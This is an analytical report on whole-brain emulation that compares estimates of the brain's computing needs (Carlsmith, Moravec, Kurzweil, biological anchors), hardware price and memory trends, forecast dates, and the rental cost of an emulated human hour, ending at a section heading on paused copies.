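The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, reducing the reference case from 22 megawatts to 20 watts would take about 41 years, or until the early 2060s if counted from the H100's release in 2022. An older estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* has efficiency doubling every three years, in which case the reduction would take about 60 years.

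Both calculations assume that the energy efficiency of memory improves as fast as that of arithmetic. Operations per joule measure arithmetic, which uses only 3.1 kilowatts of the 22 megawatts. If the energy needed to store and move data falls more slowly, closing the gap will take longer.

The trend also can't continue indefinitely. At 40% a year, chips that erase 32 bits per operation would reach the Landauer limit around 2069. Sandberg's blog post put the date around 2048 because it assumed that efficiency doubles every 1.57 years. Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before they reach that limit, since they also lose energy in their wires. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* models the highest efficiency such chips could reach, given these losses. If that maximum were 200 times the H100's efficiency, for example, the trend would reach it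 around 2038. The reference case would still draw about 110 kilowatts at that point, as much as 5,500 brains.

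## How do emulation estimates compare with the brain figures used in AI forecasting?

People who forecast AI often start from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. Their figures mostly lie between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, while emulations at levels 3 to 5 need between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹. The ranges overlap, but an emulation has to copy the mechanisms of one person's brain, while forecasters want to know how much computing would be enough, using any method, to do what people can do, such as fixing a program or reviewing a scientific paper.

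Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the forecaster to someone who wants to build a brick bridge but has only a steel one to study. Calculating how many bricks could replace the steel gives a sufficient number, but a better design might need far fewer. He defines the tasks a machine must perform by their inputs and outputs alone. He sets aside whether the machine would be conscious or continue a particular person's identity, so it could meet his standard without containing anyone's memories.

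A functional estimate is an estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities without copying its mechanisms. Some still count neurons and synapses, because these counts give a rough idea of how much computing the brain does.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. In Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he treats the retina as detecting edges and motion in a million patches of the image, ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10¹⁴. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that he had previously scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³.

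Carlsmith scaled Moravec's figure for the retina up to the whole brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got results from 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Nobody knows which of these methods is right. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different light levels and suppresses its signals during rapid eye movements.

More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks need 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s for each output cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers this weak evidence, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large. One of them uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s on a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels, while a program that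 recognises objects in much larger colour images can run ten times per second using half as many FLOP/s.

The estimates probably differ partly because they are based on different goals. Moravec aimed to match the useful result of the retina's work, while the networks reproduce its individual spikes. Estimates for the two goals differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, even though the retina is one of the best-understood pieces of neural tissue.

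Ray Kurzweil's estimates show a similar difference. His 1999 estimate, based on the number of connections, was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005, according to Carlsmith, Kurzweil based his estimates on simulations of parts of the brain. One simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ calculations per second, which implies 10¹⁵ for 100 billion neurons. Another, based on how the brain locates sounds, implied 10¹⁴. But for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic event and gave an upper estimate of 10¹⁹.

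### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates the brain's performance at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the values that Carlsmith attributes to AI Impacts, gives the same range, so one traversed edge is equivalent to one synaptic event.

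To convert the brain's estimated TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at a few computers and found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The conversion from TEPS to arithmetic speed depends more on the computers than on the brain. At the growth rates that Zanichelli and colleagues report, the ratio of peak arithmetic speed to interconnect bandwidth rises about 45-fold in ten years. If TEPS kept pace only with bandwidth, the same calculation on machines ten years newer would give an estimate about 45 times higher for the same brain. The TEPS figure is more useful, since communication limits brain simulations more than arithmetic does. But it relies on the same synapse counts and firing rates as the other estimates, so it isn't independent support for them.

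### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He estimated the computation needed to model the brain's signals, scaled up from one part of the brain, measured communication within the brain, and used physics to set an upper limit.

His main range comes from modelling the signals. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. He allows between 1 FLOP per event, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, and 100, which is enough to also model how the synapse's effect rises and fades. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

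Computing when neurons fire adds a similar amount. The simplest unit from artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes about a million. For 100 billion neurons, the range is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Learning could double the computing required. Simple learning rules take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and gradient descent, the usual training method for artificial networks, takes about twice as much computing as running the network without learning. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event. He expects glial cells, electric fields and other signalling to add little, mainly because most computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary.

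The physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, under which the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. This limits the brain itself, but a computer might need many operations to imitate what the brain does with a single erasure. Carlsmith thinks the method isn't conclusive, though he finds related arguments persuasive.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are personal judgements. He is a philosopher by training and warns that his choice of experts may have favoured people inclined towards low figures. He also assumes that the machine has all the memory and bandwidth it needs. One H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at peak but could store only a tiny fraction of the reference case's synapses.

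### The estimates on one scale

| Estimate | What it tries to match | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaled from the retina by size | Abilities | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | Abilities | 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith, main range | Abilities | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Level 3, groups of neurons | Mechanisms | 10¹⁵ |
| Reference case, point neurons | Mechanisms | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Abilities | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
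| AI Impacts, from communication | Abilities | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Level 4, spiking neurons | Mechanisms | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upper estimate | Personality | 10¹⁹ |
| Networks that predict retinal spikes, scaled up | Spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Level 5, electrophysiology | Mechanisms | 10²¹ |

The reference case falls inside Carlsmith's range because his method also amounts to a network of simple neurons. Two assumptions explain the gap between his figures and the higher emulation estimates. The highest reading of level 4 updates every synapse 1,000 times per second, while Carlsmith counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens at most once per second on average. Level 5 gives every neuron 10,000 compartments, while he allows at most one. The difference in compartments alone accounts for the factor of 10,000 between the top of his range and the level 5 total.

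Carlsmith expects even one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment per neuron to be more than a machine needs to match people's abilities. One reason, which Dario Amodei pointed out while he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, is that a neuron's branches form a tree. For example, adding up 1,000 inputs and then applying one nonlinear operation might take 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 of the inputs separately and pass on their results, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree can't have more branches than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. But this limit assumes that the program already processes every input at every time step. If it works only when spikes arrive, recomputing the branches at every step could increase the computation 100 times or more.

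Beniaguev and colleagues provided evidence for a higher figure when they trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculated that this network needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. He suspected that a smaller network would be enough, and the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron later matched the same model with about a thousandth of the arithmetic. That implies about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain, which is still above Carlsmith's range.

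Simulating a mechanism can also take far more computing than the mechanism itself performs. Carlsmith considers the V100, an older graphics processor with 20 billion transistors that can each switch about a billion times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor switch and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 200,000 times less. If brains are similar, counting spikes and synapses could greatly overstate how much computing an AI needs.

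A discovery that reduced the compute needed to match the brain's abilities might not reduce the compute needed to emulate a particular person's brain. For example, thousands of neighbouring neurons often vary together in a way that about ten variables can describe. An AI could compute those variables instead of simulating each neuron, but this would work for an emulation only if the differences between the neurons had no effect on the person's memories or later learning.

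### From running a brain to training an AI

A computer fast enough to run an AI with human abilities is of little use without the software. Machine learning produces the software by training, which means running the system many times and adjusting it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that takes 10¹⁰ FLOP to process one image but took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work in a 2020 forecast known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, and when someone would be able to afford it. Her estimate combined several comparisons with biology. One used the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Another used all the computing done by animal nervous systems over evolution.

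The comparisons that used the running estimate most directly assumed an artificial network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. In simplified form:

training FLOP = FLOP/s to run × seconds per attempt × number of attempts

The seconds per attempt are the time horizon, which is how long the AI has to act before it can tell how well it did. For illustration, a billion attempts at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s need 10²⁴ FLOP if each lasts one second, 9 × 10²⁸ if each lasts a day, and 3 × 10³¹ if each lasts a year. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years. In this formula, that choice changes the total by a factor of more than 10 million, while Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000.

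An emulation skips this training because the person has already done the learning, and the results are in the brain's wiring and chemistry. The emulation's makers have to scan the brain to recover them. Tracing the neurons in that scan would take 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much computing as the largest AI training runs so far, and fitting the model would add to that.

### The objections to biological anchors

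Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected Cotra's whole method. He argued that the resources evolution used to produce the brain are a poor guide to what engineers will need, because engineers can find a completely different design. Carlsmith's approach partly answers this objection, because he estimates how much compute would be enough, and a better design could only lower that amount. He also lists constraints that human designers can escape. A brain has to grow from a small genome, fit inside a skull, run on little energy and use slow, unreliable parts, and evolution could never start again from scratch. On the other hand, the brain may easily perform some chemical or analogue operations that a digital computer would need a great deal of compute to imitate.

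In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) reviewed Cotra's forecast and found that no new kind of AI had overturned the trends. Progress had come mostly from more computing and steady improvements in using it. He still thought Cotra's median date, in the early 2050s, was about twenty years too late. He attributed most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, based mainly on a study of image classifiers, while later estimates for leading models were about 200%.

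She had expected effective computing to increase 3.6-fold each year, including growth in hardware and spending. John Crox checked a later version of the model against data from Epoch AI and found a 10.7-fold annual increase. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 700. With the new numbers, that version gives a date of 2030.

A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, maintains that Yudkowsky's criticism still stands, mainly because estimating the computing an AI needs was the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. The corrected date shows that the model's output depends heavily on growth rates unrelated to brains. It doesn't settle the argument, because a date can match what forecasters currently believe and still be wrong.

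Another objection is that the range of possible requirements is too wide to guide a forecast. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The range also narrows when converted into years, because growth is fast. At 3.6-fold annual growth, the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range correspond to about seven years, and at 10.7-fold to about four. But going from one-second to one-year attempts adds 13 years at the slower rate, so the range of dates was still wide. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time Alexander wrote.

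Better training methods let an AI reach a given ability with less computing, but they don't affect when emulation becomes possible in the same way, because they don't reduce the number of synapses in a brain. They could help an emulation project mainly with tracing neurons or building simplified neuron models.

### What current AI systems add

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest published estimates for later models are near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP in the lifetime comparison. They still exceed the lifetime figure if a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

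Forecasters have since moved away from comparisons with the brain, because they can now measure AI systems directly. The forecasting group AI Futures bases its 2026 forecasts on the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programming, and AI companies' revenue. According to FutureSearch, in April 2026 two of the group's forecasters moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because the task lengths measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

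The computing used to run the leading models is harder to establish than that used to train them, because companies mostly keep their models' sizes secret. As a rule of thumb, a language model does two FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At ten tokens per second, faster than people speak, that is 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A hypothetical model with a trillion active parameters generating 100 tokens per second would need 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Long inputs and running many copies on one problem add to this.

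If a model of that size could do everything a person can, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ would be more than enough, and his range would be too high as an estimate of what those abilities require. Emulations would still need as much computing as before. Such a model gets its abilities from training data and has its own internal structure, so we couldn't learn from its success whether an emulation built from point neurons would preserve someone's memories or would also need the neurons' branches and chemistry.

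Failures are just as hard to interpret. If a model makes mistakes that people don't, it may have had too little computing at run time, but it may also have had the wrong training data or no way to keep learning. Even if more run-time computing clearly fixed the failure, that would show only what that model's design needs.

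## When does hardware become cheap enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom fitted trends to past hardware prices and extended them to estimate when $1 million would buy enough memory or processing power to meet their requirements for emulating a human brain in real time. They also estimated when $1 billion would be enough, for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### The roadmap's trends and dates

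Each trend is expressed as the time it takes for a dollar to buy ten times as much. For working memory, this was 4.8 years. For processing, there were two trends, one slow and one fast.

The slow trend comes from ordinary computers, whose instructions per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. Arithmetic on non-integer numbers improved a little more slowly, so Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 6.4 years for a tenfold gain. The fast trend, a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, comes from lists of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Those lists give speeds but generally not prices, so they took the price of one machine, Roadrunner, which reached about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 for roughly $100 million, and assumed that speed per dollar would grow as fast as speed. This is risky because supercomputers can also get faster when buyers spend more.

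The calculation for either trend is

first year = base year + D × log₁₀(requirement / (budget × amount per dollar in the base year))

where D is the number of years per tenfold improvement.

| Level | Memory for $1 million | Compute for $1 million, slow trend | Compute, fast trend, as printed | Compute for $1 million, fast trend, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
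| 5. Electrophysiology | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6. Metabolites | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 10. Single molecules | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 | 2119 |

The last column differs from the printed dates because the roadmap's formula doesn't produce those dates with the $1 million budget in the column heading. For level 4, it gives 2026 with $1 million and 2019 only with $100 million, the price of Roadrunner. The slow dates match their stated budget. A budget of $1 billion makes the memory dates 14.4 years earlier, the slow compute dates 19.1 years earlier and the recomputed fast dates 11.1 years earlier.

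The errors in the roadmap's compute totals also affect these dates. With the corrected totals of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for level 4 and 10²¹ for level 5, the slow trend gives 2049 and 2062, so the extra detail of level 5 delays an emulation by 13 years instead of 26.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. They expected emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. A mouse, for example, has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, which brings its dates forward by 19 years on the slow trend and 11 on the fast one.

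### Testing the forecasts against real machines

El Capitan sustained 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a typical supercomputer of this class costs $600 million. At that price, El Capitan provides 2.9 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar.

AI accelerators are cheaper per operation because they use shorter numbers. If an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, its peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic works out to almost nine times as many FLOP/s per dollar as El Capitan.

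| Forecast or machine | FLOP/s per dollar in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Slow trend | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| El Capitan, 64-bit benchmark | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| H100, 16-bit peak | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Fast trend | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |

These figures support the slow forecast. El Capitan reached its speed per dollar about three years earlier than the slow trend predicted and seven years later than the fast trend predicted. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, speed per dollar rose tenfold every 6.5 years, or about every six years after correcting for inflation. The speed of the fastest machine rose tenfold every five years, but its price also rose about sixfold over the whole period.

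Even the H100 falls short of the fast trend by a factor of nine. Much of its 16-bit speed would be useless to a brain simulation because it comes from circuits that multiply matrices. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the chip peaks at about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is less per dollar than El Capitan provides in 64-bit arithmetic.

The memory forecast was much less accurate. The roadmap's trend implied that $1 million would buy 88 petabytes of memory in 2024. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes, so even if memory made up only a tenth of its price, $1 million would have bought about 0.09 petabytes, a thousandth of the forecast. El Capitan's fast memory costs more than ordinary memory, but ordinary memory at an assumed $3 per gigabyte would still fall short of the forecast by a factor of more than 250.

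Sandberg and Bostrom worried more about the speed of memory than its price. In their data, access times improved only tenfold every 18.9 years, so they expected machines to hold more and more data that could not be read quickly. They suggested using many processors, each with its own memory. Modern machines work this way, but for simple neuron models the price of that memory has become a larger obstacle than its speed.

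### What the hardware costs, and new dates

The reference case needs 2.5 petabytes, or 46% of El Capitan's fast memory, and 46% of the machine's price is about $280 million. Buying 31,000 H100s to hold the synapses would cost about $1.2 billion, because an H100 cluster has less memory per dollar. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a lower estimate of 20,000 GPUs for a human brain simulated with the simplest neurons, which would cost $800 million at the same price per GPU. A mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs, or $800,000.

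A billion-dollar project could therefore have bought enough hardware for the reference case in 2024, at least with a machine like El Capitan. The next table estimates when smaller budgets will be enough, based on El Capitan's 2024 price, if arithmetic per dollar keeps rising tenfold every 6.5 years.

The trend for memory is less certain. El Capitan has 540 times as much memory as the Earth Simulator had in 2004, which is a tenfold increase every 7.3 years. That rate compares whole machines without adjusting for price. The roadmap's trend line implies that memory cost about $40 per gigabyte in 2007. If the price fell to $3 by 2024, it would have dropped tenfold only every 15 years. The table shows both rates. For level 5, it uses the recomputed 10²¹ FLOP/s and the upper memory estimate of 48 petabytes.

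| Model and budget | Compute at full benchmark speed | Compute at 1% of that speed | Memory, tenfold every 7.3 years | Memory, tenfold every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case, $1 million | 2025 | 2038 | 2042 | 2061 |
| Reference case, $100 million | Before 2024 | 2025 | 2027 | 2031 |
| Reference case, $1 billion | Before 2024 | Before 2024 | Before 2024 | Before 2024 |
| Level 5, $1 million | 2060 | 2073 | 2051 | 2080 |
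| Level 5, $100 million | 2047 | 2060 | 2037 | 2050 |
| Level 5, $1 billion | 2040 | 2053 | 2029 | 2035 |

A project needs both enough compute and enough memory, so the later date applies. In the reference case, the memory date is always later. This is true even in the column for 1% of benchmark speed, which is more realistic for compute because the largest brain simulations have used only 1 to 2% of what their machines can do. For level 5, the compute date is later at the larger budgets. At $1 million, which date is later depends on how fast memory gets cheaper.

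Accepting a slower emulation or using low-precision arithmetic would make the compute dates earlier but wouldn't change the memory dates. If the emulation may run a hundred times slower than a brain, the compute dates come 13 years earlier. If a level 5 program could use the H100's full 16-bit speed, the compute date for $1 billion would move from 2040 to about 2034.

The date when a project can afford enough compute depends more on the level of detail than on the budget. Spending $1 billion instead of $100 million brings that date forward by 6.5 years. Moving from level 5 to level 6 multiplies the compute required by 10,000 and delays the date by 26 years, to 2066 for a billion-dollar project whose hardware runs at full benchmark speed. Faster growth in arithmetic per dollar would change later dates the most. If it rose tenfold every 3.7 years from now on, the same project could afford level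 5 in 2033, seven years earlier, and level 6 in 2048, about 18 years earlier.

### The memory shortage

Memory may not get cheaper for several years. Kwak Noh-jung, who runs the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, expects the industry's worst-ever shortage in 2027 and expects demand to exceed supply beyond 2030 (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*). In August he said that the boom would last at least through 2030 and that a sharp fall in prices had become less likely than in the past (Lee, 2026, *There Are No Signs of a Memory Downturn*).

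Kwak has an interest in this forecast, because investors value a memory maker more highly if they expect high prices to last. He made the July remarks on the day SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion by listing its shares in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*. The memory market has also had repeated gluts, which tend to follow when makers build factories in response to a shortage. Still, new factories take years to build, so a shortage lasting several years is plausible.

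If a dollar buys no more memory at the start of 2031 than it did in 2024, every memory date in the table moves seven years later. At the faster of the two rates, the reference case would then cost $100 million in 2034 instead of 2027 and $1 million in 2049 instead of 2042. If prices also tripled from their 2024 level, that would add another three and a half years. The delay would hardly affect a billion-dollar level 5 project, because compute would be too expensive for it until at least 2040.

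### A model that includes scanning and neuroscience

Sandberg combined the hardware forecast with guesses about when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. In his 2014 model, an emulation arrives once there is affordable hardware, a working scanner and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a running model. He drew each input at random and repeated the calculation 100,000 times.

In the model, the required level of detail centres on detailed electrophysiology and typically varies by one level in either direction. The budget is between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and typically succeeds about ten years later. The neuroscience starts at the same time, but the time it takes varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. The hardware forecasts come from curves fitted to random samples of historical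 data. These curves eventually level off because physics limits what a computer can do.

| Hardware data and curve | Median date | Middle half of dates | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% of scenarios |
| Nordhaus's data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% of scenarios |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | Does not apply |

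In the first version, his main one, the probability of an emulation before 2040 is 2.4%. Hardware arrives last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The medians cover only the scenarios in which an emulation arrives. With Nordhaus's data, slightly more than half of the scenarios never produce one, so including them all would change the median from 2059 to "never". Although its growth never stops, the exponential version gives later dates because it follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

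The hardware curves also include some impossible futures. The main version's 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, one dollar buys 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of matter. At one bit per instruction, a dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit.

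He warns that the results mostly combine his own guesses and that readers should take them "with a great deal of salt". He left out memory because he guessed it would become affordable many years before processing. That now looks wrong for simple neuron models, since in the reference case memory becomes affordable after processing. Including memory would delay some of the early dates, but it would matter less in scenarios that need level 5 or above.

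### Projections from simulation research and a survey

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (Igarashi, 2025) extrapolates trends in supercomputer performance, as well as in cell-type classification, the mapping of connections and large-scale recording of neural activity. It estimates that simulating a whole mouse brain at the cellular level could be possible around 2034 and a marmoset brain around 2044, with a human brain likely after 2044.

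The ten years between his dates for mouse and marmoset correspond to a ninefold increase in neurons. At the same rate, the 134-fold increase from marmoset to human would take another 22 years, until about 2066. This extrapolation from his dates is rough, since the difficulty of collecting data may not scale with the number of neurons.

Such dates are too late if network size is the only criterion. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* predicted in 2019 that exascale machines of the 2020s, about 100 times as fast as the K computer, could run spiking models of the whole human brain. In 2026, the simulator CerebroSim ran a network with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on such a machine. But three of Igarashi's four trends concern measurements of real brains, and a larger machine does not provide those.

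Neuroscientists expect to wait longer still. In the survey *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated roundworm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The median estimates for a human were a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. The 2125 date is imprecise because respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

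### Will hardware decide the date?

The roundworm is the best evidence that something other than hardware is holding emulation back. It has about 300 neurons, and Schons argues that the hardware of the 1980s could run models of organisms this small. Yet nobody has emulated one, and the neuroscientists surveyed gave a median estimate of 2045 for when someone will. Schons blames missing data. Researchers have recorded at most about half of a worm's neurons at once, and less than a third when the worm can move freely, because its head moves too fast for the microscope to follow.

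Progress in recording has been slower than progress in computing. Schons compares five cells sampled 200 times per second in the 1980s with a million cells sampled 20 times per second today. That is a 20,000-fold gain, not the 1,000-fold gain he states, and it works out to tenfold about every nine years. At that rate, recordings would cover a whole mouse brain (14 billion samples per second, by his figures) in the early 2050s and a human brain (17 trillion) around 2080. These dates assume that the methods can reach deep tissue, but optical recording currently covers an area only a few millimetres wide.

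Mapping the brain's wiring is also expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues report that reconstructing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original roundworm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons thinks new methods could map a mouse brain for $100 million in about five years, whereas a 2023 estimate put proofreading alone at $7 billion to $21 billion. Even at Schons's price, about $1.40 per neuron, a human map would cost roughly $120 billion, more than 400 times the $280 million of hardware in the reference case.

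*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) says that computers are nearing the scale of the human brain and asks whether the brain's complexity will now be a bigger challenge than its size. After the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire that biologically realistic simulations would need much more experimental data and model building.

This argument is strong for point neurons, because the hardware for them already exists. It is weaker for level 5, where a billion-dollar project might wait until the 2040s or 2050s for compute, about as long as recording a whole mouse brain might take. If an emulation needs level 6, hardware could easily be the last thing to arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom named raw computing power, along with funding for large scanning facilities, as the factor most likely to hold emulation back. More hardware would also help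 the neuroscience by letting researchers fit and compare models faster.

Which of these comes last also affects how many emulations can run at the start. If hardware is the final obstacle, the first emulation uses up a project's whole budget. There is also warning, because emulations of smaller animals will already work. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime. In a quarter of such cases in Sandberg's model, $1 million would pay for several billion emulations as soon as the first one worked.

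## What would an hour of emulated human life cost, and would it pay?

An hour of emulated life in the reference case would cost about $91,000 at rental prices from late 2026. The reference case needs 31,000 H100 chips to hold its synapses, and an H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table applies the same price to a lower and a higher compute estimate and compares each result with a wage of $50 an hour.

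| Case | H100s needed | Cost per subjective hour | Multiple of a $50 wage | Orders of magnitude it must fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | $3 | 0.06 | None |
| Reference case | 31,000 | $91,000 | 1,800 | 3.3 |
| Level 5 at 10²² FLOP/s | 10 million | $30 million | 590,000 | 5.8 |

The first row uses Carlsmith's estimate of the compute needed to match human abilities, and assumes that the chip runs at its peak speed. A program that matched those abilities might do a person's job for $3 an hour, but it would not be an emulation.

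The last row uses the roadmap's printed total for level 5, which may be ten times too high. If the total is instead 10²¹ FLOP/s, the hour would cost $3 million and the price would have to fall by 4.8 orders of magnitude. Both figures assume the H100's peak 16-bit speed. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, even the lower total would take about 15 million chips and cost $44 million an hour.

Rental prices are also uncertain. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). At those rates, the reference case would cost between $85,000 and $109,000, though an order for 31,000 connected chips might not get either price.

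Newer chips hold more data but cost more to rent. About 8,700 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 GB each, could store the reference case. EconoTimes put the B300's rental price at $10.85 an hour in late November, while an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* listed it at $7.19. At those prices, an emulated hour would cost $63,000 to $94,000. Schons's lower estimate of 20,000 GPUs gives $59,000 at the H100 price. Running the reference case at five times real speed would reduce its cost to about $18,000 per subjective hour.

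### Hardware, electricity and the rest

The rent for the reference case can be divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Dollars per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $40,000 per chip, including server and network, over five years | 28,000 | 31% |
| Electricity | 30 megawatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | 3,000 | 3% |
| Everything else | The remainder of the rent | 60,000 | 66% |

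The remainder pays for buildings, staff, interest, hours when nobody rents the chips, and profit. Interest at 8% a year on the $1.2 billion purchase price would be about $11,000 an hour. Much of the rest probably reflects a shortage of chips. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026)).

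The hardware share is similar for the newer chips. In the United States, a server with eight B300s sells for $770,000 to $1.2 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a repost that cites third-party listings. At those prices, 8,700 chips would cost $19,000 to $30,000 an hour if the purchase price were spread over five years.

An owner who paid only for H100s and electricity would spend $31,000 per emulated hour, over 600 times the $50 wage. The electricity alone would cost 60 times the wage. For emulation to break even, the hardware would therefore have to use far less power as well as cost less.

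### What a paused copy costs

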